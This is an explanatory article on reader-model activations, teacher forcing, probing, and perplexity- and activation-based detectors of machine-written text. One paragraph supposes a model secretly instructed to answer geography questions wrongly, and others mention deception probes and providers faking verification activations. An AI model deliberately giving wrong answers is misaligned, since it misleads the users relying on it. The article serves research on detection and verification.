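# What a model's activations reveal about text it reads but did not write

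## What happens inside a model when it reads text it did not write?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece of it. Most people use these models to write, but the same network can also process text it did not write, such as a newspaper article, a student's essay or another model's answer. Anyone who has the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training, can record the internal values that the network computes as it processes the text. Researchers use these recordings to look for machine-written text, false statements, invented answers and deception, and they can often distinguish such texts from others. It is harder to establish what the recordings reflect. They might reflect what the author knew, what the model reading the text can recall about the subject, or just how expected the wording is.

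The author can be a person or a model. The reader model is the one whose internal values researchers record while it processes the text. Some papers call it an observer, a proxy or a surrogate.

### From tokens to activations

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The language model then looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token. In Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, each vector has 4,096 entries. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention mixes some information from the vectors at earlier positions into each vector, and a small network then transforms each vector separately. The vectors that come out of each layer are the model's activations, or hidden states, so there is one vector per token per layer.

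In these models, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the text after a word cannot change the activations at that word. A single pass over a text gives one last-layer vector for each position, and *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) states formally that this vector depends only on the tokens up to and including that position.

To predict the next token, a final step called the softmax turns each last-layer vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, as the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains. To generate text, the model also needs a sampler, a component outside the network that picks a token from the distribution and appends it to the text. The network then runs again to predict the next one.

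In teacher forcing, a researcher feeds the model a finished text, and the model predicts each next token without sampling one. The term comes from training, where *Soft Teacher Forcing* (2026) describes the procedure as the implicit standard. The model receives the whole true sequence at once and bases every prediction on the true preceding tokens, not its own guesses. The procedure works just as well on a trained model. After "The capital of Australia is", the model may put most of its probability on "Canberra", but if the text continues with "Sydney", the model predicts the following token with "Sydney" in its context.

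### The same tokens give the same activations

A network's activations depend only on its weights, the tokens in its input and their positions. When a model writes, the sampler adds each chosen token to the input without any record of how it was chosen. With the same weights, context and positions, a sequence of tokens therefore produces the same activations, up to rounding, whether the model sampled it or a researcher supplied it.

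*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) studies how a customer could check that a company renting out a model really runs the advertised one. It notes that generating text token by token and processing the finished text in one pass involve the same mathematical operations. The checker can therefore feed in the prompt and answer together and obtain the activations at every position, often at three to five times the throughput of token-by-token generation. *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) uses the same method in laboratory work: the researchers first let the model generate its answer, then ran a teacher-forced pass over the prompt and answer together and took the activations from that pass.

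For the same reason, matching activations do not prove that a model wrote the text. Karvonen and colleagues observe that a dishonest provider could run the right model over any text and submit activations that pass the check.

Researchers borrow the terms "on-policy" and "off-policy" from reinforcement learning. Text is on-policy for a model if the model sampled it in the current context, and off-policy if it came from anywhere else, even if someone placed it in the model's own turn of a conversation. The network receives no input recording where the text came from, so any difference in activations between the two must come from the text itself. Activations can still differ because a model's own samples consist mostly of tokens it rated likely. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) finds that post-trained models (base text-prediction models given further training as assistants)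 make more confident predictions over their own answers than over other models' answers.

The qualifier "up to rounding" is needed because computers store these numbers at limited precision, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and the order of the additions changes with the hardware and the server's load. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts, the route can also depend on other people's requests in the same batch. While a model is writing, a tiny difference can change which token it picks, and everything after that token then diverges. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which 1,000 runs of the same input through a large Qwen model, always taking the most likely token, produced 80 different outputs. Teacher forcing prevents this divergence because the text dictates every token, so only the numerical noise remains.

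The condition also concerns tokens, and the same text can be split into tokens in more than one way. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) runs reader models over other systems' answers. It tokenizes each answer separately from the prompt and puts a space in front of it, so that the text is split consistently where the prompt and answer meet.

### Who rereads, and with what context

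If a model rereads its own answer in the original context, with every instruction and every token of its reasoning in place, it reproduces the activations it had when it wrote the answer. This is the only situation in which someone can record the model's original state afterwards.

A model rereading its own text can't recover its original activations if part of the context is missing, because the activations at each position depend on everything before it. For example, suppose an operator secretly instructs a model to get geography questions wrong, and it wrongly answers "Sydney". Its activations while writing that answer reflect the instruction, but if it later rereads the answer without the instruction, they reflect an unexplained mistake. At most, the model may be able to guess that something prompted the mistake.

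Missing context is common in practice because many current models write hidden reasoning before they answer, and software may later remove that reasoning. *RTPO* (2026) reports that the format for Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba, deletes it before the next step of a task. The model then continues from its visible comments, its tool calls and their results. According to Anthropic's *Context editing*, Claude Opus 4.5 and later Opus models keep all earlier reasoning in context by default, while Haiku models up to 4.5 keep only the last turn's. Whether a model can return to the state in which it wrote an earlier answer may therefore depend on a product setting.

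A model that reads text by another model or a human never had the author's activations. A human author has beliefs and intentions, but no activations to recover.

Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) measured all of these situations in *TOPLOC*, though their aim was to catch cheating providers. They recorded the 128 largest values in the last layer's activations as the model wrote, recomputed them in a single pass over the finished text, and counted how many no longer agreed in rough magnitude (the exponent of the stored number).

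| Who rereads | Disagreements among 128 values |
|---|---|
| Same model, same prompt, on various hardware and software | at most 28 (22%) |
| Same model, altered prompt | at least 67 (52%) |
| Different model | at least 125 (98%) |

The alteration behind the figure of 67 was a short instruction to praise tacos in every response. Ong and colleagues concede that subtler changes to a prompt would be harder to detect, so the loss of context is a matter of degree. The 98% for a different model shows that the second model does not reproduce the author's activations, but it doesn't measure how much that model could work out about the author. The thousandth number in one model's vector has no particular relation to the thousandth number in another's, so two models could hold much the same information about a text and still fail this comparison completely.

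### What reaches the reader from the author

Information theory puts a limit on that. Let A stand for whatever the author knew or intended, T for the text together with any context that the reader model receives, and R for the reader's activations. Influence runs along a single line, from author to text to activations:

A → T → R

The mutual information I(X; Y) of two quantities is the amount by which learning one reduces, on average, the uncertainty about the other. For any chain of this form, the data-processing inequality holds:

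I(A; R) ≤ I(A; T)

The inequality means that no computation on a text can yield more information about its author than the text contains. It is a standard theorem and applies to a reader model of any size, but it assumes that the text is the model's only source of information about the author. If the training data included the author's later confession, the model's weights could also hold information about the author, and the assumption would fail.

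Transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, also seem to lose almost no information. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that, under standard conditions, two different inputs almost surely produce different activations at the last position. They found no collisions in billions of comparisons across six models. They also built an algorithm that recovers the exact text from one layer's activations. At each position, it tries candidate tokens from the vocabulary until one reproduces the recorded vector. The proof assumes idealised arithmetic, and a model can be deliberately built to have collisions, for instance by giving two tokens the same starting vector. With those caveats, the two sides of the inequality are equal, meaning the activations keep all the information in the text.

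*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) used the same reasoning to show that the activations of BERT, an earlier language model, cannot contain more information about a sentence's grammar than the sentence itself does. This raises the question of why anyone would study the activations instead of the text.

Information can be present but inaccessible. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of intercepted messages in cipher. The messages carry a great deal of Shannon information about the enemy's plans, but an observer with limited computing power can use none of it until someone decrypts them, even though decryption adds no information about the plans. The paper defines a measure of information relative to a restricted class of predictors, and by that measure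 computation can create usable information. This doesn't contradict the theorem because, as *Data Checklist* (2024) explains, transforming the input makes existing information easier to use without adding any.

A model reading text does something like decryption, using the great deal of world knowledge in its weights to interpret every sentence. Nothing in the letters of "The capital of Australia is Sydney" marks the sentence as false, so a simple classifier that saw only the letters would have little to go on. A model that has learned that Canberra is the capital may represent the falsehood in a form that a simple classifier can detect. The model has added knowledge about Australia, which doesn't make the author's reasons for writing "Sydney" any more accessible.

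The cipher comparison also applies when one model reads another model's answer. If the reader receives the full original context, the text and context together determine the author's activations exactly, because anyone with the author's weights could recompute them. In Shannon's sense, no information is missing. But the reader has its own weights and not the author's, so it is like someone who has the ciphertext without the key.

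### Three explanations for one signal

If a reader model's activations differ between two sets of texts, there are three possible explanations. The activations may track the author's knowledge, meaning what the author knew or believed when writing, whether or not the reader model has that information. They may track the reader's knowledge, meaning what the reader model can recall or work out about the content. Or they may track plausibility, meaning how expected the wording or content is, regardless of whether it is true.

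The sentence about Sydney could come from a traveller who believes it, a swindler who knows it is false, or a novelist writing dialogue for a confused character. If the reader model receives only that sentence, its activations are the same in all three cases because the tokens are the same, so no method of analysis could tell the authors apart. Only surrounding text can distinguish them, such as the rest of the swindler's pitch or the chapter in which the character speaks. When that text is included, the explanations predict different things.

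| If activations track | Traveller | Swindler | Novelist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author's knowledge | grouped with sincere statements | grouped with statements the author disbelieves | also disbelieved, but with no intent to deceive |
| Reader's knowledge | false | false | false, unless the reader represents truth within the story |
| Plausibility | depends on how common the error is | depends on how well the pitch prepares for it | may look quite normal for this character |

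The reader's-knowledge explanation also predicts that the signal will vanish if the swindler lies about something the reader model never learned, such as the name of the swindler's cat, instead of the capital of Australia. If the signal remained, and the wording did not reveal the lie, the author's knowledge would become the better explanation.

Plausibility also differs from truth because equally false statements can be more or less plausible. Sydney is famous and often appears near the word "Australia", so "The capital of Australia is Sydney" may be only mildly surprising to a model. "The capital of Australia is Wagga Wagga" is just as false and probably much more surprising. Context changes these expectations too. After a page showing that the novelist's character is hopeless at geography, "Sydney" might become more likely than "Canberra", and activations that tracked plausibility would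 represent the false sentence as the normal one.

Ordinary text rarely separates the explanations so clearly. Models learn most of their facts by predicting text, and true statements tend to be more expected than false ones. This is a persistent problem for probes meant to detect truth, because they may be detecting how expected a statement is instead. An author and a reader model trained on much the same web pages will also often be ignorant of the same obscure facts, so a detector that responds only to the reader's uncertainty could predict the author's mistakes quite well with no access to the author's knowledge. An experiment has to break these correlations deliberately for its result to favour one explanation.

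### Measuring expectation, and probing for the rest

Direct measures of plausibility, at least of wording, all come from the probabilities the model assigns. The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after "The capital of Australia is" a model gives "Canberra" 80%, "Sydney" 15% and "Melbourne" 5%. With natural logarithms, the surprisal of "Canberra" is 0.22 nats and that of "Sydney" is 1.90 nats.

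Entropy measures how uncertain the model is before it sees the token. It is the expected surprisal, the average over all possible next tokens v, each weighted by its probability p(v):

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

Here it comes to 0.61 nats, whichever token actually follows. Had the model given "Canberra" 99%, the entropy would be close to zero.

A model's perplexity on a text is the exponential of its average surprisal over the text's tokens. A perplexity of 10 means that the average surprisal is the same as if the model had been choosing among ten equally likely tokens each time.

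When a model's text is sampled directly from its own distribution, the surprisal of the sampled tokens equals the entropy on average, as Asvin G. and Lindsey point out. This need not hold for text from another author, where surprisal can be well above the entropy.

No formula exists for properties such as truth or deceit, so researchers train a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict a property from activations. They collect labelled texts, record the reader model's activations and fit the probe on part of the data. The probe is usually linear, which means it multiplies each number in the activation vector by a weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. Researchers then test it on texts it has not seen, because a probe that takes thousands of numbers as input can easily memorise its training examples.

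The usual score is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If a deception probe gives two lies scores of 0.9 and 0.6 and two honest statements 0.7 and 0.2, the lie scores higher in three of the four pairs, and the AUROC is 0.75. Numerical precision can affect the score. When Rathmayr and colleagues accidentally ran a model at a different precision from the one they had used to fit the probe, the AUROC fell by 0.02 to 0.16. A high AUROC also does not show which property the detector is tracking. If every lie in a test set is also false and oddly worded, a detector can do well by tracking the author's belief, falsehood or odd wording.

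Researchers disagree about how powerful a probe should be. Pimentel and colleagues argue for the best-performing probe available, however complex, because it gives the tightest estimate of how much information the activations contain. Rathmayr and colleagues deliberately keep theirs linear, because a more complex probe can compute the answer itself, which makes it hard to tell what the model has represented from what the probe has worked out. The second position seems more useful for studying a model that is reading text. The activations contain practically everything in the text, so a strong enough probe could in principle work out a property that the model had not. A simple probe at least tests whether the model has put the property into an accessible form.

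Even then, a probe's success shows only that the information is present, not necessarily that the model uses it. To find out, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes. Asvin G. and Lindsey did this in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Its activations contain orderly, easily decoded traces of both the entropy of the coming prediction and the surprisal of the token just read. Pushing the activations along the entropy trace for the model's own text hardly changed the actual entropy of its predictions, but pushing them along the surprisal trace raised or lowered it, depending on the direction of the push.

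## How much can perplexity tell about who wrote a text?

The simplest detectors of machine-written text use no probe. They average the probabilities that a reader model gives to each token, and attribute the text to a machine if it is predictable enough. *C-HAT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of detectors for Chinese text, states the underlying assumption that machine text tends to follow the distribution its generator learned, so a language model may give it a higher likelihood than human text. The score measures how predictable a text is, and it helps identify the author only to the extent that predictability is correlated with authorship, which varies a great deal between collections of text.

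### Why machine text is often predictable

The sampler is one reason. *STADEE* (2023) explains that generators usually draw from the most likely tokens because this keeps the text readable. Rare tokens therefore go missing, whereas people don't limit their word choice this way. For the benchmark in *Detecting the Machine* (2026), Baidya, Baidya and Chawla had the open model Mistral-7B answer 15,000 questions at typical settings. A temperature of 0.7 shifted probability towards the likelier tokens, and a "top-p" of 0.9 cut off the unlikeliest ones, up to about a tenth of the total probability.

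The other reason is that most language models learn from much the same web text, so a token that one model rates likely is usually likely for another. Each reason corresponds to a term in a standard identity. If an author picks tokens with probabilities r, and the reader model predicts them with probabilities p, the average surprisal is

H(r) + D(r‖p)

H(r) is the entropy of the author's choices. D(r‖p), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra surprisal caused by the difference between the reader's predictions and the author's habits. Restricted sampling lowers H(r), and shared training data keeps D(r‖p) small. Human writing usually has higher entropy than generated text, but a generator whose habits differ enough from the reader's predictions can still produce more surprising text than a human does.

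Here is the arithmetic for two invented texts of four tokens each. The surprisals are in bits, so the logarithms are base 2 instead of natural.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text A, probability | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/8 | |
| Text A, surprisal | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1.75 bits |
| Text B, probability | 1/4 | 1/16 | 1/8 | 1/32 | |
| Text B, surprisal | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 3.5 bits |

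When surprisal is measured in bits, perplexity is 2 raised to the average surprisal. Text A has a perplexity of about 3.4 and text B about 11.3, so a detector with a threshold of 6 would attribute A to a machine and B to a person. In practice, four tokens are far too few to judge by. If the last token of text A were an unusual surname with a probability of 1/2,048, its surprisal would be 11 bits, the average would rise to 3.75 bits, and A would look more human than B.

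### Ranks

Some detectors use a token's rank, its place in the reader model's list of predictions, instead of its probability. *GLTR* (2019) colours each word of a text by rank: green for the top 10, yellow for the top 100, red for the top 1,000 and purple for the rest. Its reader was the smallest GPT-2 model, with 117 million parameters. In one machine-written sample, most words were green or yellow, very few were red and none were purple. According to *STADEE*, *GLTR* also trained a simple classifier on the number of words in each of the four bands.

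A token's rank and probability carry somewhat different information. A token with a probability of 5% may be the top prediction at the start of a sentence, where almost anything could follow. "Melbourne" also had a probability of 5% after "The capital of Australia is", but it ranked third. *DetectLLM* (2023) therefore divides the average surprisal by the average logarithm of the rank. This ratio is generally larger for machine text, perhaps because machine text differs from human text more in rank than in probability.

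*Unveiling Spectral Mechanisms in Training-Free LLM Text Detection* (2026) groups all these scores as measures of the average shift that restricted sampling causes. They are all weakened by the fact that the average also depends on subject and genre, since a recipe is more predictable than a poem regardless of who wrote it.

### Comparing a text with its alternatives

Later detectors try to correct for this by comparing the text with other texts that could have stood in its place. *DetectGPT* (2023) generates those alternatives by rewriting. A second model, T5, blanks out some short spans of the passage and fills them in again, which produces many slightly different versions. The reader model scores the original and every version, and the detector subtracts the average score of the versions from that of the original:

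d(x) = log p(x) − average of log p(x̃)

Here x is the original and x̃ is a rewritten version. Machine text tends to sit near a local peak of probability, so most small changes make it less likely and d is large. Changes to human text are more mixed, with some raising its probability and others lowering it. *DetectGPT* shows that d approximates the curvature of the log-probability around the passage, or how sharply it falls in all directions. This works only if the rewrites are sensible, because random substitutions would lower the probability of any text.

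Scoring dozens of rewrites is slow. *Fast-DetectGPT* (2023) considers alternatives to each token instead of alternatives to the whole passage, and a single pass of the reader model already supplies those. Zhou and Zhan (2026), in *CrisisFake*, give the formula:

d = Σ(ℓₜ − μₜ) / √(Σνₜ)

At each position t, ℓₜ is the log-probability of the token that appears in the text, μₜ is the average log-probability over all possible tokens, and νₜ is the variance. If one model supplies all the probabilities, −μₜ is the entropy, and the numerator is the total entropy minus the total surprisal. In the Canberra example, where the entropy was 0.61 nats, "Canberra" would add about 0.4 to the sum and "Sydney" would subtract about 1.3. Text sampled directly from the reader's distribution would score near zero on average, because its surprisal matches its entropy, while restricted sampling pushes the score above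 zero.

Binoculars, a method from 2024, makes a similar comparison with two related models, an observer and a performer. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood*, for example, use the base model Falcon-7B as the observer and its post-trained version as the performer. Researchers describe the score as the ratio of perplexity to cross-perplexity, though in Zhou and Zhan's implementation both parts are logarithms:

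B = [−Σₜ log qₜ(xₜ)] / [−Σₜ Σᵥ pₜ(v) log qₜ(v)]

The performer's probabilities are q and the observer's are p. The numerator is the performer's average surprisal at the actual tokens, and the denominator is the average surprisal the performer would have had if the observer had chosen every token. A low ratio indicates machine text. Text B above had a surprisal of 3.5 bits. If the denominator were also 3.5 bits, the ratio would be 1. If the denominator were 5 bits, the ratio would be 0.7, and the same text would look much more like a machine's.

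### The missing prompt

Suppose someone asks a model to write a letter of complaint from a lighthouse to a tax inspector. The model has the request in its context as it writes, so "lighthouse" and "tax" are likely words. A second model that reads only the letter lacks that context and is less likely to predict either word. For that second model, the letter's perplexity may be as high as that of a person's writing, even though the first model gave every token a high probability.

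Jiang, Schwab and Li (2026), in *SPADE*, measure how much a prompt c explains a text x with the pointwise mutual information:

PMI(x, c) = log q(x | c) − log q(x)

The first term is the log-probability that a model q assigns to the text after the prompt, and the second is the log-probability it assigns to the text alone. Texts A and B in the table could be the same four tokens of the letter, read first with the request and then without it. Their total surprisal is 7 bits with the request and 14 bits without it, so the request lowers the surprisal by 7 bits. Removing the request raises the perplexity from 3.4 to 11.3.

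Binoculars corrects for part of this. Once the lighthouse has appeared, both models' predictions become less certain, which raises the denominator of the fraction as well as the numerator. But the correction relies on the preceding text, so it can't make the first mention of the lighthouse less surprising.

In *Once a Response, Always a Response*, Bao, Ren and colleagues (2026) try to restore some of the missing context without knowing the prompt. They begin every text with the same introduction, which says that the reader model is a helpful assistant and generated the following content at a user's request. In the base models of four small model families, this raised the likelihood of machine text more than that of human text. Their full detector takes a text's average log-probability under a post-trained model with the introduction, then subtracts its average under the corresponding base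 model without the introduction. With Llama-3-8B as the reader, the detector reached an average AUROC of 0.956 over five test sets, compared with 0.901 for Binoculars and 0.804 for raw likelihood.

Bao and colleagues suggest that a text implicitly retains a dependence on its prompt, but a simpler explanation seems sufficient. The generic introduction contains nothing about lighthouses or tax, so it can only make the style of an assistant's answer more expected. If so, the detector still measures how plausible the text is, but assuming an assistant wrote it, and a person who writes like an assistant would presumably get a higher score too.

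### Small readers and shared predictability

If these detectors worked by recognising a particular author, the best reader model for detecting a model's text should be that same model or a closely related one. Mireshghallah, Mattern and colleagues (2023), in *Smaller Language Models are Better Black-box Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, tested this with *DetectGPT*'s curvature score. They had 15 generators each continue the first 20 tokens of 300 human texts, then scored the results with 23 reader models.

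The best fully trained detector overall was OPT-125M, one of the smallest models. On average, its AUROC was only 0.07 below what generators achieved on their own text. On ChatGPT's text it scored 0.81, while OPT-6.7B, from the same family but with about 50 times as many parameters, scored 0.58 and GPT-J-6B scored 0.45. Partly trained detectors did better still. Pythia-160M came within 0.05 of the generators' scores on their own text after 5,000 to 50,000 of its 143,000 training steps, and for each Pythia model tracked through training, the final version was the worst detector.

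The probabilities models assign may explain why small models distinguish human from machine text better than large ones. A large, fully trained model predicts human writing well, so it gives human and machine text similar probabilities. A small model predicts human writing poorly but still gives high probability to text from models of its own size or larger, because it has learned the common patterns of the language, and machine text consists largely of those.

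Detection worked slightly better when the scoring model was related to the model that wrote the text. On text from OPT-6.7B, the model itself scored 0.91, its relatives 0.87 to 0.89, and the unrelated GPT-Neo-125M 0.86. These small differences suggest that most of the signal comes from the text being predictable to language models in general, and only a small part is specific to the generator. A detector of this kind can therefore work without information about which model wrote the text, but it gives little evidence of which one did.

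Small readers do not always do better than large ones. Baidya and colleagues found that GPT-2 Small did slightly better than the much larger GPT-2 XL on ChatGPT's answers (0.910 against 0.892) but slightly worse on Mistral's (0.907 against 0.931).

### Why the benchmarks disagree

Baidya and colleagues obtained some of the best recent results for plain perplexity. They tested five small readers from the GPT-2 and GPT-Neo families on two question-answering datasets: HC3, which pairs human answers with ChatGPT's, and ELI5, which pairs them with Mistral-7B's. They matched the human and machine answers for length, because machine answers tend to be longer. Perplexity separated the two with an AUROC of 0.891 to 0.931, though both generators are old by the standards of 2026. The median perplexity of the machine answers was 0.24 to 0.45 times that of the human ones, a range that includes the ratio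 of 0.30 between texts A and B.

*Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (Creanga and Dinu, 2026) reports a very different result for Binoculars, an AUROC of 0.217, on M4, a collection whose machine text came mostly from a model called Bloomz. The table compares these results with others from 2026. An empty cell means the study did not report that combination.

| Corpus | Reader | Likelihood or perplexity | Binoculars | Source |
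|---|---|---|---|---|
| HC3 | GPT-2 Small | 0.91 | | Baidya and colleagues |
| ELI5 | GPT-2 XL | 0.93 | | Baidya and colleagues |
| HART | Falcon-7B | 0.76 | 0.91 | Tang and colleagues |
| DetectRL-X | Falcon-7B | 0.56 | 0.68 | Tang and colleagues |
| GEN | Falcon-7B | 0.43 | 0.46 | Tang and colleagues |
| RAID | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.75 | 0.90 | Jiang and colleagues |
| RAID | Qwen3-8B | 0.78 | 0.72 | Jiang and colleagues |
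| M4 | not stated | | 0.22 | Creanga and Dinu |

An AUROC below 0.5 means that the detector usually ranks a human text as more machine-like than a machine text. At 0.217, it does so in about 78% of random pairs. The score still helps separate the two groups, since reversing it would give an AUROC of 0.783, but a detector's user has to choose the direction before knowing who wrote the texts.

Reversing a likelihood detector's scores doesn't fix it if machine text is less surprising than human text for some generators and more surprising for others. With Falcon-7B as the reader and the direction fixed beforehand, Tang and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.028 for likelihood on text from GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. Almost every machine text was more surprising than almost every human one. On text from the larger GPT-OSS-120B, the AUROC was 0.783 with the same reader. The overall figure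 of 0.43 for GEN looks like a weak signal, but it combines results from eight generators, including these two with opposite results.

On M4, perplexity and the ratio gave opposite results. Creanga and Dinu measured an average GPT-2 perplexity of 30.2 for machine text and 40.0 for human text, so the machine text was more predictable, as usual. The ratio can still reverse the order. The natural logarithms of those perplexities are 3.41 and 3.69. If the ratio's denominator were 3.1 for the machine text and 3.9 for the human text (invented values), the ratios would be 1.10 and 0.95, and the human text would look more like a machine's. Another possible explanation is a sign error. Low ratios indicate machine text, so someone who forgot to reverse the sign before computing the AUROC would get 0.217 instead of 0.783. Creanga and Dinu's description of the test doesn't rule out either explanation.

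The choice of reader can also change which method works better. On RAID, Binoculars clearly outperformed raw likelihood when the reader was Llama-3.1-8B, but did worse than it when the reader was Qwen3-8B. Jiang and colleagues suspect that the newer model's training in reasoning and instruction-following changed the probabilities Binoculars relies on, but they did not test this.

Short texts are especially difficult because the average covers so few tokens. Zhou and Zhan took posts about disasters, often only a sentence or two long, and had a Qwen model write new posts from the same facts. They ran Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars with several model families, and also asked models directly whether a person or an AI had written each post. Across 14 such configurations, the AUROC ranged from 0.402 to 0.517.

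Even where likelihood performs poorly, the reader's probabilities can contain a better signal. Tang and colleagues' detector scores each token twice, once with all the preceding text as context and once with only the token just before it. It then measures whether the actual token gained more from the longer context than the reader's own predictions would have gained on average. The detector reached an AUROC of 0.94 on GEN, 0.92 on DetectRL-X and 0.98 on HART. So machine and human text in GEN differ consistently in how words depend on earlier context, and average surprisal misses this difference. The detector's performance still depends on the reader. When Tang and colleagues replaced Falcon-7B with its post-trained version, the AUROC on GEN fell to 0.80, mainly because human texts received higher scores.

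### False alarms on human text

Koike, Dugan and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Text Detectors are Membership Inference Attacks*, offer a theory that helps to explain which human texts these detectors will get wrong. They prove that the best possible score for deciding whether a model M wrote a text is a ratio:

Λ(x) = P_M(x) / P_Q(x)

The ideal ratio is P_M(x)/P_Q(x), where P_M(x) is the probability that the model produces the text and P_Q(x) is the probability that human writers do. A detector based on raw likelihood uses only P_M(x), so it flags a standard legal clause or the opening of a business letter as machine-written. People are also very likely to write such text, so its ideal ratio would be unremarkable. Nobody knows P_Q exactly, so detectors have to substitute something for it. Koike and colleagues interpret the comparisons in *DetectGPT* and Binoculars as such substitutes.

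Memorised text is harder to distinguish from machine-written text. Koike and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, the same ratio is also the best score for membership inference, the task of deciding whether a text was in a model's training data. An ideal model gives each text a probability equal to its frequency in the training data. If a text occurred five times when its natural frequency predicts one occurrence, the ratio is 5, and even the ideal detector would tend to classify it as machine-written. The proof assumes a model of unlimited capacity that fits its training data perfectly, whereas real models are usually trained on most texts only once. Still, when Koike and colleagues tested a dozen published methods on both tasks, those that did well on one tended to do well on the other (a rank correlation of about 0.7). Binoculars, which was built to detect machine-written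 text, was also the best at detecting training text.

Being in the training data seems to lower an ordinary document's surprisal less than being machine-written does. *Synthetic Data Can Mislead Evaluations* (Naseh and Mireshghallah, 2025) used a membership test based on low average surprisal. With GPT-Neo 2.7B as the reader, the test distinguished Wikipedia passages in the training data from unseen human ones with an AUROC of 0.66. Replacing the unseen passages with continuations by Llama 3.1 lowered the AUROC to 0.20, meaning that in about 80% of pairs the Llama text looked more like training data than the actual training data did. False alarms from memorisation therefore probably come mostly from texts that appear many times on the web, such as software licences, scripture and famous speeches. The ratio in Binoculars may not help much with those, because both models give each next token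 of a memorised passage a probability close to 1, so the score is one tiny number divided by another.

The evidence is mixed on whether formal prose carries a similar risk. Creanga and Dinu found that a RoBERTa classifier, which learns from labelled examples and doesn't use a reader model's perplexity, flagged 76.3% of human abstracts from the research archive arXiv. Their perplexity baseline had an AUROC of 0.755 on arXiv texts but performed at chance on Wikipedia. The arXiv score was measured within one genre, though, so a threshold chosen on casual writing could still misclassify many abstracts.

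The threshold matters as much as the AUROC. On RAID, raw likelihood with Qwen3-8B had an AUROC of 0.78, but when Jiang and colleagues set the threshold to flag 5% of human texts, it caught only 8% of machine texts, hardly more than the 5% that random flagging would catch. Thresholds also transfer poorly between kinds of text. Tang and colleagues set their detector's threshold to flag 5% of human texts in English, but it flagged 11.82% of human texts in Spanish.

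## Do hidden states show authorship that word statistics do not?

Perplexity reduces a text to one number, so a detector that uses the full activations can look for differences between human and machine text that perplexity misses. Activations can't add information about an author that isn't already in the text, but they might make authorship easier to detect. To find out whether they do, researchers need to compare a detector that uses activations with one that only counts words.

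### How the detectors work

An activation-based detector needs a reader model, whose weights stay fixed, and a collection of texts labelled as human or machine. Vishnyakov and Gaintseva (2026), in *SV-Detect*, use the small open model GPT-Neo-2.7B as the reader and build the detector in four steps:

1. Run the reader over each text and average its activations over all tokens, which leaves one vector per layer.
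2. At each layer, fit a logistic regression that separates the vectors of human texts from those of machine texts. Its weights, rescaled to length 1, point from human towards machine text.
3. Project each text onto this direction by taking the cosine of the angle between the direction and the text's vector.
4. Combine the scores from all layers in a second logistic regression, which outputs the probability that a machine wrote the text.

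If a(x) is the average vector of text x at some layer and v is the direction there, the score is

s(x) = ⟨a(x), v⟩ / ‖a(x)‖

A simpler way to find a direction is to subtract the average vector for human text from the average for machine text. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the vectors had two entries instead of thousands, and that the averages were (4, 1) for human text and (1, 5) for machine text. Subtracting gives (−3, 4), or (−0.6, 0.8) after rescaling to length 1. If a text's score is its cosine similarity with this direction, the human average would score −0.39 and the machine average 0.67. A new text at (3, 4) would score 0.28, which is closer to the machine score.

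*RepreGuard* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses principal component analysis instead. It pairs each machine text with a human one, subtracts their activations, and takes the direction along which these differences vary most. A text's score is its average projection over tokens and layers, and the detector compares the score with a threshold. The paper tests this method on DetectRL, a benchmark of abstracts, news, stories and reviews with machine versions by ChatGPT, Claude-instant, PaLM and Llama-2-70B. With Llama-3.1-8B as the reader, it reports an average AUROC of 0.949, compared with 0.890 for the perplexity-based Binoculars, 0.839 for a fine-tuned RoBERTa classifier, and 0.545 for directly asking a model whether a machine had written each text.

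These figures are probably not true AUROCs. Binoculars learns only a threshold from the training texts, and an AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so its score shouldn't change with the training set. But its reported score on Claude-instant's text ranged from 0.575 to 0.739 depending on the training set, which is more like how accuracy at a learned threshold would behave. On Claude-instant's text from the same benchmark, *Steer-to-Detect* (Liang and Li, 2026) reports 0.877 for Binoculars and 0.983 for *RepreGuard* trained on ChatGPT's text.

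*RepreGuard* also failed completely with GPT-Neo-2.7B as the reader, scoring 0.497. But this model's activations do contain a usable sign of authorship. When Vishnyakov and Gaintseva trained both detectors on RAID, another benchmark, with GPT-Neo as the reader, *RepreGuard* reached an AUROC of 0.550 and *SV-Detect* 0.999. The differences between paired texts probably vary most in ways unrelated to authorship, such as topic, so the principal component can miss a distinction that logistic regression finds.

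Liang and Li change the reader's activations before measuring them, by adding one learned vector at every token of a middle layer. The later layers then process the result as usual. Training adjusts the vector until human and machine texts are well separated in the last layers. The detector averages the activations over the final part of the text and projects them onto the difference between the two classes' typical directions. After training on ChatGPT's text, it had the same AUROC on Claude-instant's text as *RepreGuard* (0.983). With a threshold that flagged 1% of human texts, it caught 83% of the machine texts, while *RepreGuard* caught 79%. Since the later layers are nonlinear, this method is a stronger probe than a linear one, and it may create some of the separation it measures.

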